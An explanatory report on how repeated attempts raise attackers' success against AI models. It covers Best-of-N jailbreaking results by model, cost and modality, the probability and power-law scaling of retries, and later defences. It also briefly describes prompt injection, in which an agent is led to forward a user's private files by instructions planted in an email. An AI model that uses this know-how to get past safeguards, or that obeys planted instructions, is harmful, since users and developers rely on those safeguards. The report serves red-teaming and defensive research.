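# How retries and repeated sampling raise attackers' success against AI models

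## Random errors, retries and repeated attacks

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Most systems built on such models pick the continuation partly at random, which makes them *stochastic*: the same request can get different answers. This randomness causes occasional errors, such as a broken table from an assistant that normally returns a well-formed one. Engineers usually deal with these errors by running the step again. But an attacker can also repeat a harmful request, and a model that refuses it nearly every time may still occasionally grant it. How much the attacker gains depends on how the model draws its output and on which results the surrounding system treats as failures and retries.

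### How a language model draws its output

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position, so an answer of 500 tokens involves 500 draws. Because each token depends on the text before it, a different draw early in the answer can change everything after it.

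*Temperature* is a setting, T, that controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. The software divides every logit by T before applying softmax. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27% at T = 1, 88% and 12% at T = 0.5, and 62% and 38% at T = 2. As T falls towards zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 100%. Division by zero is undefined, so at T = 0 the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

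Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but a model using it can still give different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He describes asking a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Transforming Decoder-Only Transformers for Accurate WiFi-Telemetry Based Indoor Localization* (2025), for instance, overlooks this variation and treats temperature 0 with a fixed random seed as a guarantee of identical outputs.

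The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size influences the order in which the chip adds numbers. How busy the server is therefore affects the last digits of each logit. This usually doesn't change the output. But when the top two tokens have nearly equal logits, a difference in the last digit can swap their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and two runs of the same prompt diverge from that token on. The server would produce the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls what everyone else sends.

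When Thinking Machines replaced the usual routines with ones that add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fixed-order routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to do a job that took the standard software 26. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one fixed prompt at temperature 0 in five batch arrangements. In a batch of eight, the output diverged at token 58 from the output produced when the prompt ran alone; in the other arrangements it matched. Because the test used a single prompt, it shows that such divergence happens but not how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that the accuracy of greedy decoding varies across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The variation almost vanishes when the software computes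 at higher numerical precision. Model providers do not promise perfect repeatability either. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Google describes its output as mostly deterministic, and OpenAI recommends setting a seed to reduce the remaining variation.

This residual noise probably matters little to an attacker. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) saw outputs vary at temperature 0 when they attacked commercial models, but judged that numerical noise contributed little to their success. They could get much more variation by changing the request itself. An operator can remove the model's random sampling by setting the temperature to 0, but attackers can still vary their requests at random.

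### Attempts, retries and two meanings of best-of-N

An *attempt* is one run of a system on an attacker's input, with its own random draw. A *retry* is a run made because a person or program classified the previous result as a failure. *Resampling* is a broader term for drawing another output for the same input, whether or not the first one failed. For example, a program that requests five answers to a question and compares them is resampling but not retrying.

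The attacks take two main forms. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who types to the model directly. In *prompt injection*, a third party puts instructions in material the model reads. For example, an AI agent (a model connected to tools so that it can act) might read a user's email. An attacker sends a message with instructions to forward private files, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the agent. For prompt injection, an attempt is one run of the agent on the planted text.

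A *judge* decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, but in large experiments it is often another language model, whose verdicts also vary randomly. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with ten responses, of which seven are plainly harmful and three are borderline, where the judge's verdict is a coin toss. The judge could record a success rate of 100% on one pass and 70% on another, even though the attack and the responses are the same.

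"Best-of-N" names both a reliability method and an attack. In *best-of-N selection*, the reliability method, the operator draws N outputs for a request, a scorer rates them, and the system keeps only the highest-rated one. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, the attack that Hughes and colleagues introduced, the attacker sends up to N random variations of a harmful request and stops as soon as a judge finds a harmful answer. Both use the variation in a model's outputs, but they differ in who chooses among them. In selection, a harmful output does damage only if the scorer prefers it to the others, whereas a jailbreaking attacker sees every output and needs only one harmful answer, so refusals add only time and fees.

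### The chance of at least one success

Write p for the per-attempt success probability, the chance that one attempt with a given request succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that two in a row fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability that all N fail is (1 − p)^N. Either all of them fail or at least one succeeds, which gives

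P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for a model that solves mathematics problems and for an attacker who jailbreaks it, since the algebra does not depend on whether success is desirable.

If a step fails at random 10% of the time, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so two retries make failure rare. Retries help attackers in the same way. If a safeguard stops an attack 99% of the time, the chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

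| Per-attempt success probability | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | above 99.999% |

When N × p is small, the chance of at least one success is close to N × p, so ten times as many attempts give about ten times the chance. The chance can never exceed N × p, even when the attempts are not independent. Once N reaches 1/p, the chance is about 63%, however small p is. If a defender makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a real gain for the defender only if attempts are scarce or expensive.

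The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false "success". This is one reason Hughes and colleagues checked by hand every output their automated judge flagged.

Experiments usually test many requests. The *attack success rate at N*, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests or attack scenarios in a test set for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@N does not follow the formula with a single p, because p varies between requests.

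### How components fail

Long before language models existed, engineers working with unreliable components learned to state in advance what kinds of failure a design must survive. This statement is called a *fault model*. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) supplies much of the vocabulary. A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. A failure occurs when the error affects the service the system delivers, so that the service is no longer correct.

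The mildest assumption about failure is that a broken component stops, which engineers call fail-stop behaviour. If a server crashes, the caller gets no reply within a set time and can try again or go elsewhere. A component that returns a wrong result is harder to handle because the reply arrives on time and looks like any other, so the caller has no reason to retry unless a separate check catches the mistake. Language models can fail in both ways, by timing out or by giving a fluent but false answer.

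*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) makes the harshest assumption about faults. It describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". In the sense that matters for attacks, a *Byzantine fault* is therefore one where the component behaves as an adversary would want. (Avižienis and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for failures that look different to different users.) Such faults are hard to protect against. If the generals can send only unsigned messages, agreement is possible only when more than two-thirds of them are loyal, so a single traitor can prevent agreement in a group of three.

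Lamport and colleagues also show that a defence that works against random faults can fail against an attacker. They consider processors that sign their messages with a number, so that others can recognise a forgery. If a faulty processor malfunctions at random, a simple formula for the signatures is enough, because the chance of producing the right one is one in P, and the designer can make P as large as necessary. If someone who wants to disrupt the system is operating the processor, that calculation no longer holds, because the forger will not be guessing at random, and the designer has to use cryptography.

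### The assumption behind retries

Retries rest on the usually unstated assumption that failures are random and unrelated to the input. This is reasonable for many ordinary faults. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied failure statistics from a commercial fault-tolerant system and observed that faults in production software are often "soft", or transient, so they may well disappear when the same operation is run again.

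Retrying doesn't help with every fault, even without an attacker. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish elusive faults, which depend on passing conditions such as a heavy load, from solid faults, which the same input triggers every time. Repeating a computation helps against elusive faults. Against solid design faults they recommend a separately designed implementation, because a second run of the same program will repeat the same mistake. A first-run error rate doesn't show which kind of fault a system has. If one system fails randomly on 10% of runs, whatever the input, and another always fails on a particular 10% of inputs, both have a first-run error rate of 10%. The chance that three runs on the same input all fail is 0.1% for the first system and still 10% for the second.

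The assumption fails when an attacker chooses the input. Timeouts affect harmless and hostile requests alike, and a retry has a new chance of avoiding one. Hostile text, however, is present in every run and pushes the output in the same direction each time. A retry resamples the model's output but doesn't remove that text. Unlike random faults from cosmic rays or overloaded servers, an attack can also be improved by searching for inputs with a higher p.

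Suppose an agent runs a step up to three times, retrying after a refusal as it would after any other failure. If random errors occur in 10% of runs, retries cut the step's failure rate to 0.1%. But if an attacker has planted text that succeeds in 1% of runs, and the agent refuses to continue in the other 99%, the same retries raise the attacker's chance of success from 1% to almost 3%, without the attacker sending anything again.

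## What the best-of-N jailbreaking experiments found

Hughes and colleagues introduced best-of-N jailbreaking in a study released in December 2024, which later appeared at NeurIPS 2025. They made up to 10,000 attempts per request against commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models they tested date from 2024, and the developers have since released several newer generations. The success rates therefore show how well those older models withstood repeated attempts, but are little guide to how often the same attack would work today.

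### The set-up

Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing safeguards. For each one, a program made small random changes that left the text readable to a person, then sent the altered request to the model at temperature 1. GPT-4o graded each answer using HarmBench's grading instructions, and the program stopped at the first answer judged harmful or after 10,000 attempts. The program always altered the original text and did not use earlier refusals to choose its changes. Later attempts were therefore no better chosen than earlier ones, and any rise in success came from the number of attempts alone.

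The automated judge sometimes flagged harmless answers, such as ones that only restated the request. The program therefore ignored very short answers and near-copies of the request, and people reviewed the answers the judge still flagged. The reviewers counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. A stricter standard would give somewhat lower success rates, although the researchers describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

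The review also lowered the success rates. By the time a reviewer rejected a flagged answer, the program had already stopped, and nobody restarted it. The request then counted as a failure even though a later attempt might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues say this is why success levels off at high N on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

### Results for text

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Cost at N = 100 |
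|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 |

When the researchers sent each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one request in 159 (0.6%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. Both models would have looked almost perfectly safe in a conventional test with one attempt per request. The costs in the table include the fees for the judge, which made up 95% of the total on the cheapest models. The researchers turned off an optional safety filter for Google's Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

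Extra attempts raise the success rate substantially, but much less than they would if every request were equally hard. If every attempt on every request had the same chance of success, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR@100 of 41% would imply a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and 1,000 attempts would succeed on 99.5% of requests. The measured figure is 63%, because some requests succeeded within a few attempts while others took thousands. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts.

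The same requests tended to be hard for every model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the number of attempts a given request took often differed between runs by a factor of ten or more.

The study also tested two defended systems. Circuit breaking is a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. After 10,000 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 52% of requests against a small Llama model with circuit breaking, compared with 94% against a Llama model of the same size without it. Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan, combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests against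 Cygnet, but this rose to 67% after the researchers changed the standing instructions that accompany each request. In most of those successes, Cygnet cut the answer short after it had already produced some harmful content.

### Images and speech

The researchers also tested models that accept images or speech. For images, they put each request into a picture as text and randomly varied the picture's appearance. For speech, they recorded people reading the requests aloud and randomly altered the sound. Both tests allowed up to 7,200 attempts.

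With images, success ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus, with 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% on GPT-4o. Images worked less well than text on the same model. On GPT-4o, for example, 7,200 text attempts reached 87%. With speech, the rates were 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on both Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o's voice service, and 87% on DiVA, an open-source model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more vulnerable to speech than to text, where the same number of attempts reached 48%.

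### Separating the two sources of randomness

Hughes and colleagues ran controls that removed first the random changes to the request and then the model's own random draw.

To measure the effect of resampling alone, the researchers sent each unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 attempts with random changes to the text succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate from resampling alone, which implies a resampling rate of about 7%. The paper gives 56% for GPT-4o, 22 times the resampling rate, and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 times the resampling rate. Those figures imply resampling rates of about 3% for GPT-4o and 19% for Claude. The paper's text has probably swapped these two models, because its cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude at the same number of attempts.

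Resampling the same text is thus a much weaker attack than varying it, but it can still succeed. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused every request when asked once, yet complied with about 7% of them over 500 identical attempts. This matters for automatic retries, which usually repeat the input unchanged. The control stopped at 500 attempts, so it doesn't show how often resampling alone would succeed with 10,000.

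At temperature 0, sending the unaltered requests 500 times gained the attacker almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack still worked when the requests were randomly changed. Its success rate on text was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The drop was larger for speech.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the changes work by adding variety to the model's outputs. But variety can help only if it raises the average chance of success per attempt. The equations in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) show that when every attempt uses a fresh random change, the chance of at least one success on a given request depends only on p averaged over all possible changes. Suppose a model always refuses a request in its original form, but one random change in 1,000 gives the attacker a 30% chance and the rest give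 none. The average is then 0.03% per attempt, and 10,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How often a successful request worked again

The researchers next took altered requests that had already succeeded and resent each one 100 times without changes. The table gives the average share of these repeats that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
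|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The simple averages of the columns are 29% and 33%. The paper gives other averages for text (20% in its introduction, 30% in its results, and 32% and 47% in a caption), which match neither each other nor the table. The abstract of the NeurIPS version by Hughes and colleagues repeats the headline success rates but gives no repeatability figure, so the per-model numbers are safer to use. Successful images worked again 25% of the time on average, and successful recordings 15%.

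Most successes were partly luck. Even the table overstates how well a typical altered request works, because the test included only requests that had already succeeded once, and requests with a high p are more likely to do so. At temperature 0, some altered requests worked nearly every time and others almost never. The second group had probably succeeded originally by chance at temperature 1.

Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the successful changes and the content of the request. Models given lists of successful and unsuccessful versions did not identify a difference between them either. A defender would therefore have had little basis for predicting which variations would succeed.

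### The fitted curve and the forecast

For each model and type of input, the researchers fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where log is the natural logarithm, ASR is a fraction between 0 and 1, and a and b are constants. The left-hand side is zero when the attack succeeds on every request, so it measures how much resistance remains. The constant b determines how fast that resistance shrinks as N grows. This relationship is a *power law*, which means that multiplying N by a fixed factor always divides the left-hand side by another fixed factor.

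Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows the pattern closely. Its −log(ASR) is 0.89 at 100 attempts, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about 1.9, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.28. Hughes and colleagues found similar values of b for many models, but quite different values of a. The models differed more in how well they resisted the first attempts than in how quickly further attempts weakened that resistance. Circuit breaking may be a partial exception, since Hughes and colleagues reported in an online discussion of the paper that it changed the slope a little compared with Llama 3.

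The researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The predictions missed the measured rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech, or 4.6 overall. They were usually too low for the more vulnerable models, partly because the method assumed that any request that had failed 1,000 times would never succeed.

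Hughes and colleagues tried to correct this by assigning those requests a small chance of success. The error for text fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But with images, the corrected forecast was too high by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The forecast thus depends heavily on assumptions about those requests, and the first 1,000 attempts provide little information about them.

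If the curve held indefinitely, the attack would eventually succeed on every request. Hughes and colleagues raise this possibility but say it needs testing at much larger N. On the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 95% success rate would require about 3 million attempts per request, some 300 times as many as the study made. The curve may not hold that far. Biroli attacked small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) up to 10,000 times per request and found that the exponent drifts as N grows.

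### Later models and defences

Hughes and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. In the same online discussion, they reported a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts, close to the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below the rate of nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, report more hopeful results for o1-mini and the related o1-preview. Across a variety of attacks, the share of outputs in which the attack succeeded often fell towards zero as the models spent more computation on reasoning, though with important exceptions. The two findings are compatible, because an attack with only a 0.04% chance of success per attempt still has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts. A defence that brings the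 per-attempt probability close to zero may therefore still fail against an attacker who retries many times.

Several groups have since repeated the attack on small open-weight models. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original method on 100 HarmBench requests, with 100 attempts at each. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B. With a published defence that tells the model to assess each request before answering it, the rates fell to 3%, 0% and 0%. A different attack in the same paper got past this defence far more often.

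Extra training can also help. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a new training method that reduced ASR@7,200 from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. Two rival training methods did slightly better on Gemma, at 8% and 10%. These models are older and much smaller than the ones companies now sell, but the results show that training can keep attackers' success rate low over thousands of attempts of a known kind.

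Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also tested simple resampling, drawing 100 responses to each unchanged request from open-weight models at temperature 0.8. For 50% of the requests, a judge model classified at least one response as harmful. Counting by keywords instead gave 100%, so the size of the effect depends strongly on how responses are judged. Even the lower figure is well above what Hughes and colleagues saw when they resampled unaltered requests on commercial models.

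No public test appears to have run thousands of random variations against the leading commercial models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of repeated attack. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. In the most successful attack, a second model rewrote each request for up to three rounds, using the target's replies as feedback. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed the answer was harmful. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so its result is not strictly comparable with the other two.

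Fixed transformations of the text were much less successful. Franco applied six of them to every request, making nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, and confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. The attacks therefore succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5, which would be the rates if each success came from a different request.

These rates are far below the 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two studies can't be compared directly because Franco judged success more strictly and made far fewer than 10,000 attempts per search. Franco also found that most successes came within the first one or two rewrites, so extra rounds added little. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite with no feedback had a 7.6% success rate, about one point below the full search. This suggests that an attacker's wording can matter more than a handful of further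 attempts. The study doesn't show what thousands of independent attempts would achieve.

Developers' own reports give little data on how repeated attempts affect jailbreak success. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, and results in line with Opus 4.8 in conversations of several turns. Those conversations don't test the effect of many fresh attempts, since each turn depends on the ones before it. Figures by number of attempts are easier to find for prompt injection. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after 100. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 also includes prompt-injection tests, but according to VentureBeat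 it doesn't show how the rates change with repeated attempts.

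## Why success grows as a power law of the number of attempts

On any single request, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially because each extra attempt multiplies it by the same factor. The curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their results looks inconsistent with this formula, because across a whole test set, ten times as many attempts divided the remaining resistance by only about two or three. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain how an exponential fall on every request can produce a power law in the average.

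Schaeffer and colleagues first checked that individual tasks follow the formula. They used data from the best-of-N jailbreaking experiments and from Pythia, a family of open language models that made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. In both data sets, failure fell exponentially on each task but as a power law when averaged across tasks. The mathematics data are stronger evidence because the jailbreaking program sent its attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so it recorded little about how often any one request would succeed again. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that these attempts are not quite independent, but expect this to have only a minor effect.

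Their explanation is that p varies between requests. When an attack changes the text at random on each attempt, p is the average over all possible changes.

### Mixing easy and hard requests

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 10% on half the requests in a test set and p = 0.1% on the other half. One attempt per request succeeds on about 5% of them. After 100 attempts per request, attempts have succeeded on nearly all of the easy half but only 9.5% of the hard half, for an overall rate of 55%. After 1,000 attempts, the rate is 63% on the hard half and 82% overall. If every request had the same 5% chance, the overall rate would be 99% after 100 attempts.

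| How p varies | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% for every request | 5% | 40% | 99% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 10% for half, 0.1% for half | 5% | 33% | 55% | 82% | above 99.9% |
| 10% for half, 1% for a quarter, 0.1% for an eighth, and so on | 5% | 35% | 67% | 84% | 92% |

All three test sets look equally safe when the attacker makes one attempt per request. For a given average p, differences between requests always lower the success rate at larger N, because easy requests soon succeed, after which further attempts at them add nothing, and each attempt at a hard request adds very little.

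Two groups are not enough to produce a power law. In the second row, failure drops quickly to about 50%, stays there while attacks on the hard group keep failing, and then falls exponentially once N passes 1,000. A power law needs a series of progressively harder groups. In the third row, each group is ten times harder than the one before it and half as large. Multiplying N by ten lets the attacker succeed on one more group, which contains half of the remaining requests. The failure rate therefore halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, from 65% to 33%, 16% and 8%. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.30, because 10^0.30 is about 2.

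### The theorem

The same reasoning works when p varies smoothly. Let f(p) be the density of p across requests, so that the area under f between two values of p gives the share of requests in that range. The average failure rate after N attempts is

F(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the behaviour of f near zero determines how F falls. If there are positive constants b and C such that

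f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1) for small p,

then

F(N) ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b) for large N.

Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is a constant for a given b. If the density of p near zero scales as p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as N^(−b).

When N is large, only requests with a small p still contribute to the failure rate, and for small p the factor (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). The integrand is then approximately C p^(b−1) e^(−Np). Substituting u = Np takes a factor of N^(−b) outside the integral and leaves the integral of u^(b−1) e^(−u), which is the definition of Γ(b).

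A rougher argument gives the same exponent. After N attempts, almost all requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, and almost all requests with p well below 1/N have failed. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the density of p is C p^(b−1), that share is (C/b) N^(−b).

A small b means that many requests have a p close to zero, so the failure rate falls slowly. At b = 1, the density of p is flat near zero, and ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate by a factor of ten. At b = 0.3, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, and the same increase only halves the failure rate. If every request has a p above some minimum greater than zero, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially instead of as a power law. This happens, for example, if p is spread evenly between 1% and 10%.

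Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild technical conditions. If failure falls as N^(−b) for large N, the density near zero must behave as p^(b−1). An attacker's success rate over many attempts therefore shows how many nearly impossible requests the test set contains.

The theorem applies to the limit of large N, where few requests are still failing and F(N) is nearly the same as −log(ASR), the quantity that Hughes and colleagues plotted. At an ASR of 90%, F(N) is 0.100 and −log(ASR) is 0.105. But at the 41% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached after 100 attempts, they are 0.59 and 0.89. Many published measurements lie in this earlier range, where the theorem doesn't guarantee a power law, so the curve's good fit there is an empirical observation about those models and requests.

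### The Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a probability that varies. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β are positive constants and B(α, β) is the number that makes the total area equal to 1. Near zero, the density behaves as p^(α−1), so the theorem gives an exponent of α. The exact failure rate is also easy to find. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the power of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another Beta function:

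F(N) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)].

As N grows, the ratio Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N) approaches N^(−α), which leaves

F(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is α/(α + β), or about 9%, which is the success rate after one attempt. The exact formula gives 74% after 100 attempts, 89% after 1,000 and 96% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by about 2.5 (10^0.4). If every request had the same 9% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on more than 99.9% of requests.

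The Beta case also shows why progress slows. Among requests that have already failed n times, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + n). With the same values of α and β, this is 9% at the start, 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The chance falls because the easy requests have already succeeded, leaving mostly hard ones, not because the attempts get worse or the model becomes more resistant.

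Schaeffer and colleagues described the measured values of p with a close relative of the Beta distribution. They had to add a parameter for the largest p, because in most cases no task had a p above 10%, and in some cases none had a p above 1%. Their exponents for text attacks on commercial models run from 0.26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 on GPT-4o mini, so making ten times as many attempts divides −log(ASR) by 1.8 on the first model and 3.1 on the second. On the mathematics problems, the exponent rises steadily with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest, so larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in attempts.

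### Llama 3 8B and the role of the test set

One model in the jailbreaking study, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Its −log(ASR) fell faster than any power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack could succeed on every request within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the fall in the average. (Hughes and colleagues published a lower success rate, 94%, for a Llama model of this size, probably because of their manual review.) On each request, the chance of failure fell exponentially, as it did for the other models.

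The exponent therefore depends on the model, the attack and the set of requests. Adding very hard requests to the set would lower the exponent, and removing them could make the power law disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws turn up so often because benchmark designers choose tasks with a wide spread of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern. Neither is a strong reason to expect the same exponent on real attackers' requests.

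The power law also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one particular thing. That attacker's chance of success follows the exponential curve for a single request. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have only a 1% chance of success.

### A change to exponential growth

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens beyond the simple power law. The first, *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), argues that a strong enough attack changes the form of the curve. It studies requests with adversarial text attached, which it calls prompt injection. This report counts that as a form of jailbreak because the user sends the text directly to the model.

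Their basic argument concerns the safest request in the population. Suppose that even this request has some minimum chance of success per attempt, p_min. The chance that it survives N attempts is (1 − p_min)^N, and no request does better. Halder and colleagues show that the average failure rate is then approximately

F(N) ≈ K e^(−μN) N^(−ν),

where K is a constant, μ = −log(1 − p_min), and ν measures how rare the nearly safest requests are. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, p_min and μ are zero. Only the power law is left, and ν plays the same part as b in the theorem. If μ is above zero, the exponential factor eventually takes over, once N is larger than about 1/μ. With a p_min of 1%, for instance, this happens after roughly 100 attempts.

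Adversarial text can produce this change if it raises p on every request, including the hardest. To show how this might happen, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model of text generation based on spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with many stable arrangements. Each output is a string of +1s and −1s, and the likely outputs fall into clusters, one of which counts as unsafe. The adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that pulls outputs towards the unsafe cluster. With a weak field, some prompts still have almost no chance of an unsafe output, and the failure rate falls as a power law of the number of attempts. With a strong field, every typical prompt has a substantial chance, and the failure rate falls exponentially. One mechanism can therefore produce both patterns, but the derivation does not establish that real language models work this way.

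Halder and colleagues then tested several open models from the Llama and OLMo families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 520 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and 200 from HarmBench. They sent each request up to 128 times at temperature 0.6, either unchanged or with adversarial text from one of two published methods, GCG and AutoDAN. A small Mistral model judged the answers.

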